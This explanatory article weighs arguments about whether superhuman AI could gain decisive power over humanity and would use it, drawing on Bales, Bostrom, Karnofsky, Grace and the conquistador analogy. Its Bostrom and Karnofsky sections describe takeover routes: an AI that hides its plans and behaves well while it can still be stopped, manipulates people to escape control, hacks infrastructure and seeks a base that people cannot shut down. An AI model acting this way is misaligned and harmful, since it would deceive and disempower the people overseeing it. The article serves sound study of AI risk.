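# Whether superhuman AI would gain decisive power over humanity, and whether it would use it

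## What it means for an AI to have power over people

Some researchers expect that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will one day be far more capable than humans and will then end up with more physical and economic power than all of humanity. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out this view before disputing it. On this view, superhuman AI would gradually come to control the future by gathering power and resources, which its greater intelligence would make easier to get. Some sceptics reply that intelligence does not lead to power so easily. Others accept that AI would gain this power but doubt that it would use it against people or to run their lives.

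People have worried about this for about as long as computers have existed. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing warned that a machine able to think might think better than people do. Even if people kept the machines "in a subservient position", for instance by turning them off at strategic moments, he thought humans as a species would feel "greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He went further in a lecture the same year, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", arguing that the machines would soon outstrip human powers, would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect them to take control at some stage, but did not say what they would do with it.

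### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and gave his reasons on X. He wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He predicted systems that could hack anything and "acquire real power and resources" (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*).

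Two researchers still at Anthropic backed him, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment, which means getting an AI's goals to match what people want. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks added that more senior employees were generally more worried.

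Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that same week, gave a more exact version, reported in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and says most people "could die" if that happens. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he also saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

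Critics answered that AI companies talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that suits the biggest firms. That charge is more plausible against a company preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic was, than against Coxon, who had just quit. The size of Coxon's audience, over 110 million views, is not evidence for his side. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that a nearly identical resignation post from OpenAI's Jan Leike drew 6.1 million views in 2024. He attributes much of the difference to public anger about data centres, since there was hardly any such anger when Leike posted.

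The estimates themselves are all over the place. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* has a collection of them:

- Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist: 99.99%
- Elon Musk: around 20%
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive: 10% to 25%
- Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI: 10% to 20%
- Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field: no number, but "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust"

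Hinton himself told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is making "a wild guess" from gut feeling.

Larger samples do not narrow the range of estimates much. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for existential risk from AI and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the same question, and their answers clustered tightly around 10%. Kauk thinks this is unlikely to be an independent judgment, since the models learned from what people had already written, including polls. The models' answers therefore add little to the human estimates.

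In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) instead asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question: what worries you most about AI? Most did not give existential threat as their main worry, according to the team's summary in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* This is compatible with the 2023 figures, because a person can put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and still worry more about something nearer.

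A further problem with the 2023 question is that it asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so the same number covers a world where everyone is dead and a world where everyone is alive but no longer has any say. We need more precise terms to tell these outcomes apart.

### Power-to, power-over and takeover

A superintelligence, or superhuman AI, is an AI that greatly outperforms humans in almost all areas of thought that matter. A chess program on a phone already beats every grandmaster, but it cannot draft a contract or win over an angry customer. A superintelligence would outperform people by as wide a margin in those tasks too, and in science and military planning.

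In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes two senses of "power". Power-to is the ability to bring about a wide range of results. Money, machines and knowledge give people power-to. For example, a plumber with savings and a van can do many things that a plumber without them cannot. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. A manager who can make someone work on Saturday has power over that person.

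An AI could have a lot of power to do things but little power over people. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) includes a scenario from Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, in which "self-sovereign" agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Ball counts this as a possible loss of control, and people might well be unable to stop such agents. But earning money and buying computing power are forms of power to do things, and nobody in the scenario has yet taken an order from an AI.

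Bales uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. A club treasurer who changes the locks and bank passwords and runs the club alone has taken it over in this sense. If bored members instead leave the treasurer one decision after another, they may end up with just as little influence, but the treasurer hasn't taken over. Bales also excludes cases where a group of humans uses AI to seize power from everyone else.

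The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose argument made the idea of AI takeover widely known, uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other means large enough for complete world domination. It is like the position of a Monopoly player who owns hotels on almost every street late in the game. That player can bankrupt the others almost regardless of the dice, but can also choose not to collect rent.

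### Three ways for people to lose power

Bales distinguishes three things that could happen to humans if AI systems became very powerful.

**Domination** is being subject to another's illegitimate power-over. Bales stays mostly neutral on what makes power illegitimate, but one mark of it is that the holder could use it against your interests or without regard to them. You can therefore be dominated even if the holder never uses the power, a point the philosopher Robert Sparrow has stressed about AI. Bales thinks AI systems would fairly clearly dominate people in this way if they became strong enough, so he focuses on whether they would actively use their power.

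**Incapacitation** is the loss of people's ability to build good daily lives, with food, shelter, work and company.

**Disenfranchisement**, in Bales's sense, is the loss of human influence over the course of civilisation. It applies to the species as a whole, so humanity would not count as disenfranchised if one human dictator decided everything for the other eight billion people.

The three can occur separately. Bales gives a good example in which people are disenfranchised but not incapacitated. In this scenario, humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. People eat well, work, marry and govern themselves, but they have no say in nearly everything that happens in the galaxy.

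In the galaxy case, whether the AI systems dominate people depends on why they leave the Earth alone. Bales offers two possible reasons. Humans might have weapons destructive enough to make an attack not worthwhile. The AI systems then cannot push people around without unacceptable losses, so there is no domination. Or the AI systems might have some minimal concern for human flourishing. If nothing else restrains them, people live well only as long as that concern lasts, which is domination for anyone who thinks unused power can dominate. Bales leaves open whether the case counts as disempowerment at all, since people would still have a flourishing society of their own.

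AI systems could also incapacitate people without ruling them or giving them orders. Bales mentions in a footnote that a great many systems, each taking only a modest share of resources, might together strip people of what they need, as locusts strip a field. People could go hungry in this scenario while their parliaments still met.

### Why "AI gains power" does not mean "humans lose it"

Bales uses these distinctions to argue against a short argument that sounds convincing. According to this argument, whenever one party gains power, another loses it. AI systems will gain power, so someone will lose it, probably humans.

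The meaning of "power" changes halfway through the argument. The usual reason for accepting the second premise, that AI systems will seek power, is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give reason to pursue the same means, such as resources and survival. Those means are power-to, which one party can gain without anyone else losing it. In Bales's example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer can do more than before because she grows rich, and her patients can do more because they are healthy.

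The first premise is true of power-over, because if one party comes to dominate another, the other is dominated by definition. But the second premise is about power-to, which is a different thing, so the conclusion does not follow.

Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which an honourable basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where. The coach has power over the players, but they consent to it and the coach uses it to improve their skills and careers, so it would be odd to call them disempowered. The example suggests that only illegitimate power-over comes at somebody's expense, although Bales sometimes writes as if all power-over does.

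AI could still disempower people, but anyone who predicts that it will has to supply a missing step in the argument. Bales finds two candidates.

The first is that an AI with plenty of power-to might also want power-over, either to use human labour or to stop humans from shutting it down or building a rival. This works only within a range of ability that he calls the Goldilocks zone, where the AI is strong enough to subdue people but weak enough to need their work or be threatened by their resistance. There may be no such range, because any system able to subdue humanity would have nothing to gain from doing so.

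The second candidate does not require such a band. Land, energy and factories are limited, at least in the short run, and an AI that takes them may leave people with too little, even if it has no interest in people. How much it takes depends on its goals. Bales contrasts an AI that has to advise on one share trade within the next minute with an AI that has to make as much money as possible, at any time and by any means. The second AI has a broadly scoped goal, meaning one that covers long times and large scales, so more resources always help and it has no obvious point at which to stop. If it is also misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from what its makers or people in general want, those goals may not include leaving any resources for humans.

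Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if we assume AI systems that are vastly more capable than humans and have broadly-scoped goals, but he found the arguments for this assumption speculative. AI systems have become much more capable since he wrote this in April 2024. But only three of the ten claims he says the case relies on concern how well placed AI would be to get power (its ability, its numbers, and how much people hand over to it). The other seven concern its goals and circumstances, and higher scores on tests of ability don't by themselves show whether those claims are true.

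### Could it, and would it?

Whether AI systems could gain decisive power over humanity is a separate question from whether they would use that power against people or to run people's lives.

A single probability of doom combines the chance that AI gains decisive power with the chance that it would then use that power ruinously. Suppose one person puts these chances at 20% and 50%, which gives a 10% probability of doom. Another puts them at 90% and about 11%, which also gives about 10%. They would give the same answer in a survey despite disagreeing about both chances and about what to do. The first person has most to gain from keeping AI systems away from power, and the second from getting the systems' goals right.

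Objections often address only one of two questions: whether an AI would gain decisive power, and whether it would use it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to argue that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) now describes his earlier arguments as among the first that come to mind, and says people who have studied the matter have ready replies to them. Even if the argument about wants is right, it doesn't address whether an AI would gain decisive power.

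*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first posted in December 2025, gives some idea of where people's views on AI risk differ. The researchers used language models to break down arguments about AI risk made between 2018 and 2026 by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show. They sorted the premises into present facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. Then they paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones, found 7,526 pairs that contradicted each other, and looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

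About 40% of the roots were causal claims, 26% were forecasts, 19% were present facts, and only 11% were values. The roots came from podcast guests and models sorted them, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked, and the broad result matches that of an earlier project in which opposing experts debated for months.

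LeCun and Yampolskiy stand near opposite ends of the range of estimates, though both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI ability to grow gradually, and expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for any single actor to keep a decisive lead. He also thinks defensive AI systems will be at least as smart as the attacking ones. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving and eventually modify themselves, and he holds that there is no second chance after a failure on this scale. They disagree mostly about the first question, whether any AI could get far enough ahead.

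Koçak and colleagues also grouped the causal stories they found under broader headings. One covers how quickly decisive AI capability can emerge (21 optimistic chains of reasoning and 35 pessimistic ones). Another covers whether people can engineer an AI's motivation, alignment and control (29 optimistic and 35 pessimistic). These two headings roughly match the division between "could it" and "would it". But control belongs at least partly with "could it", because an AI that people can reliably switch off does not have decisive power, whatever it wants. The argument that rival AI systems would hold one another in check also belongs at least partly there, though it appears under the second heading in the study.

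The most common optimistic story about whether AI would use its power concerns only motive. In this story, AI lacks the drive to dominate that natural selection gave humans, because people design it and evolution did not shape it. In the most common pessimistic story, which twelve speakers told, AI both gains decisive power and uses it, because it becomes vastly more capable than people and pursues goals that have no place for them.

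## Small forces that conquered larger ones, and humans among other animals

People who think an AI could gain decisive power often point to cases where a small or physically weak party gained it over a much larger one. They most often cite the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 1500s and the position of humans among other animals. Both cases are relevant to whether an AI could gain such power, but they are poor evidence on whether an AI would use it, since the conquistadors set out to conquer and an AI might not.

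### Three expeditions

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, cited the conquests in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* to respond to a view he had heard from several researchers. They thought an entity could take over the world only if it was stronger than the rest of the world combined. On that view, a new AI in a laboratory would need almost godlike abilities to do so.

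Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and destroyed his ships so that nobody could retreat. The Aztec empire had several million people, and more than 200,000 of them lived in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. On the way, Cortés fought some local peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor received him warily. Cortés took him hostage in his own palace and ruled the city through him. Then a Spanish force twice the size of Cortés's landed to arrest him for leading an illegal expedition. He marched to the coast, beat the newcomers in a surprise attack and added the survivors to his army.

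The people of the capital rose against the Spaniards, who fought their way out by night in July 1520 with heavy losses. The Spaniards took shelter in Tlaxcala, where people were already considering rebellion, and launched a general uprising from there. Smallpox was spreading through the country. For the final assault in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of his army. The Aztecs had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors. After winning, the Spaniards broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region.

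In 1532, Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire, which was bigger still, with 168 soldiers. The Incas were in the middle of an epidemic and a civil war, in which their emperor, Atahualpa, had just defeated his brother. Atahualpa let Pizarro approach because Pizarro promised peace, information and gifts. Pizarro ambushed him at the meeting, killed his retinue and gave orders through him for months before killing him too. He then took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of some Inca generals and installed a puppet ruler, Manco Inca. Manco escaped, raised a rebellion and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake Cuzco. The Spaniards also fought a civil war among themselves, and they did not fully control the region until 1572.

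Afonso de Albuquerque had a more limited aim. In 1506 he helped the Portuguese king plan the seizure of strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, which carried most of the world's trade, and by 1513 he had carried it out. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and more support from home than the two Spaniards had. His enemies had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did.

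### Weapons, experience and disease

Kokotajlo credits technology with much of the conquerors' success but doubts that it was enough. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it expertly and left, even though they would have known the country far better than he did. Kokotajlo thinks they would have lacked the cunning that the conquerors had gained from experience. The Portuguese had spent a century taking ports and building forts around Africa, the Spanish had conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. These men knew which promises they could break and which outrages people would tolerate. Atahualpa had no experience of such men and apparently did not expect Pizarro to kidnap him.

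The gap in weapons may have been wider than Kokotajlo allows. A reader commenting on his post quotes a military historian who puts Native American armies thousands of years behind those of the Old World. According to the historian, the Europeans' advantage came mostly from old technology such as horses, metal weapons and disciplined formations, and a Roman legion that reached the Americas would have had many of the same advantages. The historian also considers Portuguese warships practically unbeatable in the Indian Ocean because of their construction. If so, Afonso's success with a thousand soldiers is less surprising than it looks.

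Kokotajlo held to his view in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave in June 2020 after reading some histories. The Spaniards' guns took two minutes to reload, so they fought mostly with swords. Many of them swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and they came close to being wiped out several times. Horses are harder to play down, because small groups of cavalry routed thousands of Inca troops, though Inca armies did better once they had got used to horses.

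Matthew Barnett, another reader of the original post, thought it missed the main cause, disease. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did. It killed the previous emperor and his chosen heir, which set off the civil war, and within a few years it had killed 60% to 90% of the population. Barnett also pointed to Africa, where people had immunity to Old World diseases. Europeans did not conquer most of the continent until the late 1800s, although in his view many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas.

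Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's victories, and that even after losing 90% of their strength, the Aztecs and Incas would have been far stronger on paper than the invaders. He and Barnett mainly disagree about whether a society that loses 90% of its people keeps 10% of its power. Barnett thinks it keeps much less, because its chain of command collapses and the survivors can no longer act together.

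In Mexico the order of events favours Kokotajlo, since Cortés had already held the emperor hostage and won over the Tlaxcalans when smallpox struck the Aztecs. But disease helped break Aztec resistance before the capital fell, according to EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans*. The order of events in Peru favours Barnett, because without the epidemic Pizarro might have found no civil war to exploit. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three long histories. Peru seems a good reason to keep the caveat, although he points out that civil wars are common enough without an epidemic.

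### Whose conquest was it?

The historian Matthew Restall shows in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that black and native fighters on the Spanish side vastly outnumbered the conquistadors. Native people saw the conquest as a civil war among themselves, in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. Restall also rejects the idea that a handful of Spaniards brought down great empires quickly, and the conquest of Peru, which took forty years, supports his view. Even in Mexico, the Spaniards at first left many local rulers in place and relied on the existing system of tribute.

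Still, the Spaniards ended up in charge. For the question of AI, Restall's account makes the conquests weak evidence that a small force can beat a large one in open battle, but quite good evidence that it can take power through other people's wars.

In his talk, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which the conqueror persuades people to obey, partly by being the ruler they expect everyone else to accept. The conqueror can beat rivals one at a time and use each victory to recruit allies for the next fight. One commenter compared this to an epidemic, in which a disease that spreads just well enough to keep going can infect a huge population. Similarly, a small advantage may allow a very large conquest if each gain brings in more than it takes to hold.

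Growth by conquest does eventually stop. Another commenter observed that large premodern empires seem to level off at around 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire, which reached about 110 million, split up within a generation. Kokotajlo attributes such limits partly to distance and language barriers, which would hinder an AI much less than they hindered the Mongols.

Many conquistadors failed. Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and said that Cortés and Pizarro nearly did too. The three famous cases therefore show that a small force can sometimes win, but we can't infer from them how often.

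### The gorilla problem

Humans came to dominate gorillas without any gorilla allies. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas also gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas now have "no future beyond that which we deign to allow", as the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) writes in *Human Compatible*. People dominate even the gorillas they protect in well-guarded reserves. Russell's "gorilla problem" is the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. Bostrom made the same comparison in 2014.

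Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, complains that the gorilla comparison makes listeners feel helpless without establishing which abilities gave humans power over other animals, or explaining how a machine's abilities would become power over people who might resist. Russell answers part of this by arguing that a machine would not have to beat people at everything, since chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans and it has not helped them. That still leaves open which abilities matter.

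Katja Grace suggests, in counterarguments she wrote for AI Impacts, that humans are powerful largely because they share discoveries, accumulate them over generations and cooperate on a large scale. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's comforts come almost entirely from other people's intelligence. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made a similar point in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). He said that Intel's best chip designers, if stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to start making chips again.

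If Grace is right, an AI somewhat cleverer than any human should not be able to match a whole society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. Someone twice as clever as everyone else gets a larger share of the technology everyone uses, rather than technology that is twice as good.

Grace adds that elephants do not rule gnats, and that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Neither example is very strong. Elephants have no libraries or factories, so the first example fits her account of human power but doesn't show what happens when the cleverer party has those things. The second compares people who all use the same technology and differ far less from one another than humans do from gorillas.

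Grace anticipates the objection that humans are too alike for such comparisons, and answers it with chess. The best and worst players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo rating scale, while the gap between amateur play and random moves is somewhere between 400 and 2,800 points. So people can differ a lot in skill. But unlike a grandmaster's lead, a superintelligence's would not be confined to chess.

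She also concedes that AI systems will probably be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, so her account may leave them better placed to compete with humans than the usual account based on individual intelligence does. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from MIRI, an institute that works on AI alignment, adds that many copies of one AI could quickly share whatever any of them learned.

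Grace's point about access still holds despite this concession. What a person can do today depends on whether others employ them, pay them, listen to them and recognise their rights, and people may refuse all of this to an AI. Early humans never needed gorillas' permission to build up tools and knowledge. An AI would start out inside human society, using computers that people own, so its position would be more like that of Cortés in the emperor's palace.

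### The cat and the emus

Cegłowski's best-known objections are about animals that got the better of people. He says that if Stephen Hawking's cat did not want to get into its carrier, Hawking, a brilliant physicist who was severely disabled, could do nothing about it, however much he knew about cats. Cegłowski chose Hawking because an AI on a server, having no body, would also have to get what it wanted by talking. Albert Einstein could have grabbed the cat, but he would have had to use his muscles, and his genius would not have helped.

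Idle Words also describes how Australian troops in the 1930s set out to massacre emus with truck-mounted machine guns to help struggling farmers. The emus scattered, avoided pitched battles and won.

The cat is a good counterexample to the idea that enough intelligence gives you control over any creature by any means. It is a weaker guide to how people would fare, because people are easier to influence than cats. They can be persuaded, hired or blackmailed by text or voice. As MIRI points out, an AI that needed a cat in a carrier could hire someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and Hawking could have asked a friend. Cegłowski's example also covers only one man and one cat on one occasion, whereas cats in general live where people keep them and go to the vet when people decide.

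The emus show that better weapons do not guarantee a quick win. But Australia was trying to help some farmers and could lose without much harm. MIRI replies that repeated encounters favour the more adaptive side, and gives the example of rats, which people used to fight with clubs and cats and now fight with traps, poison and birth control. Researchers can also release mosquitoes with a gene that makes them produce only sons, which could eventually wipe out a species. The rat example is weaker than MIRI makes it sound. Learning has given people a growing advantage over rats, but not yet anything like full control, and rats still thrive in most cities.

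### What would have to carry over to AI

The comparison with Cortés holds only if an AI has some way to act in the world. MIRI thinks an internet connection is enough, because an AI could use it to trade shares, phone people, hire staff, rent computers and copy its own code. That would give it many more ways to act than Hawking had with his cat. But most of these actions depend on banks, employees and computer owners, who can refuse if they know they are dealing with an AI and have reason to worry.

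An AI would also need allies, or people who depend on it too much to resist. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which humans with AI advisers defeat humans without them, and the advisers somehow end up as the real rulers. A company or government that feared a human rival more than it feared its own AI would then be in Tlaxcala's position. The Tlaxcalans had good reason to side with the Spaniards, because they knew what Aztec rule was like and did not yet know the Spaniards.

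The conquistadors also gained from claiming, sometimes falsely, to speak for a powerful king who would soon send more troops. Kokotajlo thinks an AI could make a similar claim by telling people that any later AI they built would give them the same advice. Conquest by alliance is much harder for a party that nobody trusts, so Grace's scenario, in which people treat AI systems with suspicion, is a real alternative to Kokotajlo's.

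Finally, people would have to fail to understand the AI in time. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) gives the example of a chimp that feels safe from humans up a tree because it could never predict arrows, ladders or helicopters. The Incas, by contrast, worked out early on that the Spaniards were mere men, but misjudged what Pizarro was willing to do. People could make the same mistake with an AI if they measured its abilities quite well but were wrong about its goals.

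People today have had far more warning about superhuman AI than Atahualpa had about the Spaniards, and they are building it themselves. Russell similarly says that we have some say over AI, unlike an alien civilisation. But people would have to use that influence while they could still refuse the AI money, computers and allies. Manco Inca understood the Spaniards well enough to destroy four of their columns, but by then they already held Cuzco.

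## Bostrom's and Karnofsky's arguments that AI could overpower humanity

A new AI would begin as a program on somebody else's computers, so anyone who thinks it could overpower humanity has to explain how it would gain that power. Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that one AI could become so much more capable than everyone else that nobody could stop it. Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that AIs about as capable as a skilled human could overpower humanity if there were very many of them and they worked together.

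### How one AI could pull away

Bostrom begins with the speed at which an AI might improve, which he writes as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. But improving AI is a mental task like any other, so a capable enough AI can help. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined.

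If recalcitrance stays constant after that and the AI does all the work, its intelligence grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed interest rate. Bostrom also considers a case where every gain makes the next one easier. He supposes that people alone had been doubling the system's ability every 18 months, roughly the historical rate for chips and software together. From the crossover on, the AI adds its own growing effort. The next three doublings take 7.5 months, a bit under five months, and under three months. In this model, ability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and then becomes infinite. Bostrom offers this only as an illustration, and he expects physical limits to stop such growth if nothing else stops it first.

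Bostrom thinks computing power would probably be easy to add. When someone writes software as capable as a human, the world may already have enough computers to run many copies of it at great speed. If the software runs on one PC, a million dollars could buy it thousands of times more computing power. Bostrom accepts that the first human-level AI may instead fill a supercomputer, in which case a million dollars would not buy such an increase. Today's leading systems look much more like programs that need a supercomputer.

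Fast improvement matters for power only if rivals don't keep up. Bostrom looked at six technology races of the twentieth century and found that the second country trailed the first by between one month (putting a person in space) and 60 months (missiles whose warheads can hit separate targets). If an AI went from human level to superintelligence within weeks, the leading project would probably finish before any other had started, but if the transition took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time.

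In between, a modest lead could still be enough. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and another three to reach superintelligence, and its nearest rival is six months behind. When the leader reaches superintelligence, the rival is still three months short of the crossover. The leader could use those months to disable the rival permanently.

Followers usually catch up by copying the leader, but Bostrom gives reasons why this might fail. A project that falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's technology well enough to imitate it. An AI might also keep secrets better than a company does. Companies lose secrets when employees quarrel, leave or take bribes, but an AI's modules need not have preferences of their own, so a competitor might find no one to recruit or bribe.

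### Six superpowers

Bostrom thinks six abilities would be especially useful to an AI that wanted control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, part of Katja Grace's notes for an online reading group on the book, lists them with their uses:

- intelligence amplification, to improve itself further
- strategy, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition
- social manipulation, to win support and escape human control
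- hacking, to steal computers, money and infrastructure
- technology research, to build weapons and surveillance systems
- economic productivity, to earn money for everything else

An AI would not need all six abilities at the start, because some of them help to gain the others. An AI that was good at AI research but bad with people could improve its own social skills, and one that was good at hacking could take over computers to use for the research.

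In the takeover Bostrom imagines, researchers build an early AI that gradually takes over its own improvement. It then secretly makes a long-term plan and behaves well for as long as people could still stop it. Finally it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset so that they cannot resist. If it succeeds, the result is what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the global level. A world democracy or a world tyrant would also be a singleton, so a singleton is not necessarily bad.

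Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. An AI with a superpower in technology research can out-invent everyone else on Earth combined, so it is easy to see how it might win a war. The difficult part of the argument is therefore showing that any AI would get so far ahead.

*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who also disputes the link between intelligence and power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power. Davis replies that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. His point fits Grace's view that humans became powerful by accumulating knowledge and cooperating. On that view, humans crossed a threshold once, and nobody knows whether there is another one above them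 or whether more intelligence would just bring more of the same.

### Why a winner might hold back

Even a party with a decisive strategic advantage might not use it. Bostrom draws a comparison with the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell both favoured threatening or launching a first strike to keep the Soviet Union from getting nuclear weapons. The American government instead proposed in 1946 to hand its monopoly to an international agency and to end vetoes on nuclear matters in the UN Security Council. Stalin saw that the other members could then outvote him and refused.

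The Americans may not have had the advantage the comparison assumes. A reader commenting on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the previous instalment of the notes, points out that the Soviet Union lost a great deal of territory, much of its army and most of its factories in 1941 and 1942, and recovered. Losing a few cities might only have made Stalin overrun the rest of Europe. Grace adds that even if the United States as a whole could have dominated the world this way, no small group within it could easily have done so.

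Bostrom gives several reasons why people tend to hold back, and doubts that they would restrain an AI:

People rarely bet everything they own on a coin toss that could double it, because the second million is worth less to them than the first. An AI with a broadly scoped goal might value its thousandth factory as much as its first, and so take the bet. People also follow moral rules, settle for good enough, or act as their role requires, and they know that revolutions seldom turn out as promised. A superintelligence might not decide in these ways, and it might better predict the results of seizing power.

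Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on this chapter, gives two further reasons why an AI might be less restrained than humans from seizing power. A human majority that seizes power may soon split and face a rebellion from within, whereas a single coherent AI would not have to hold a coalition together. Conquest also does great harm. A first strike in the 1940s meant bombing perhaps 20 cities, with incalculable human and moral harm. If an AI could disarm every other country without killing anyone, that reason for restraint would mostly disappear, both for the AI and for a human government that controlled it.

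Bostrom claims only that these restraints need not apply to an AI. Engineers might well build an AI that follows rules or has modest aims.

### Several hundred million copies

Karnofsky thinks the superintelligent AI Bostrom describes would be dangerous, but that we would be in trouble long before anyone built it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he asks whether AI systems would win if people, "for some weird reason", kept building ones that worked together to overthrow humanity. By winning, he means being able to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

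Karnofsky considers AIs that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, but no more. He argues that they would be dangerous because creating the first one costs far more than running it, just as Microsoft spent a fortune developing Windows, which then runs on an ordinary computer. A company that has trained a human-level AI can use the same computers to run many copies of it.

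Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, and assumes that such an AI arrives around 2036. Training it takes 10³⁰ operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. So the computing that went into training could instead pay for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time,

which is about 300 million years. The company could therefore run some 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces, including reserves, and over 5% of all the people of working age in the world.

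The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and do research on running more copies with the same computers. Karnofsky thinks this could soon lead to billions of copies. Many might have the skills of highly paid people such as scientists, software engineers and quantitative traders, and their combined economy might be at least as big as the human one.

Karnofsky's estimate of the AIs' income is too high if they all do the same few jobs. Several hundred million new quantitative traders would each earn less than a trader does today, because they would mostly compete with one another for the same profits. The estimate is more plausible for research, since a useful discovery keeps its value when someone else makes a different one.

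The number of copies depends on how much computing it takes to train the AI compared with running it. Karnofsky says that the report's central assumptions, which use more computing for training, would give even more copies. By the same reasoning, using less would give fewer. If such an AI could be trained with 10²⁶ operations and still took 10¹⁴ per second to run, the computing used for training would be enough to run about 32,000 copies for a year. That is about the workforce of a large company, and nobody expects a large company to defeat the world's armies. The AI would have to earn, borrow or steal most of its computing power before it became the kind of danger Karnofsky describes.

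### "It has no body"

An obvious objection is that these AIs have no hands and people can unplug them. Cegłowski's story of Hawking and the cat makes a version of this objection, and MIRI replied briefly that an AI could hire someone. Karnofsky answers in much more detail. He first asks us to imagine a huge, fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who want to bring down our civilisation and can reach us only through the internet. Most of us would worry about them, even though they could not physically touch anyone.

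Karnofsky thinks the AIs' weak point is that most of them would run in a few places, which people could attack or shut down if they realised what was going on. So the AIs would need a base that people could not easily switch off, and he describes several ways they could get one.

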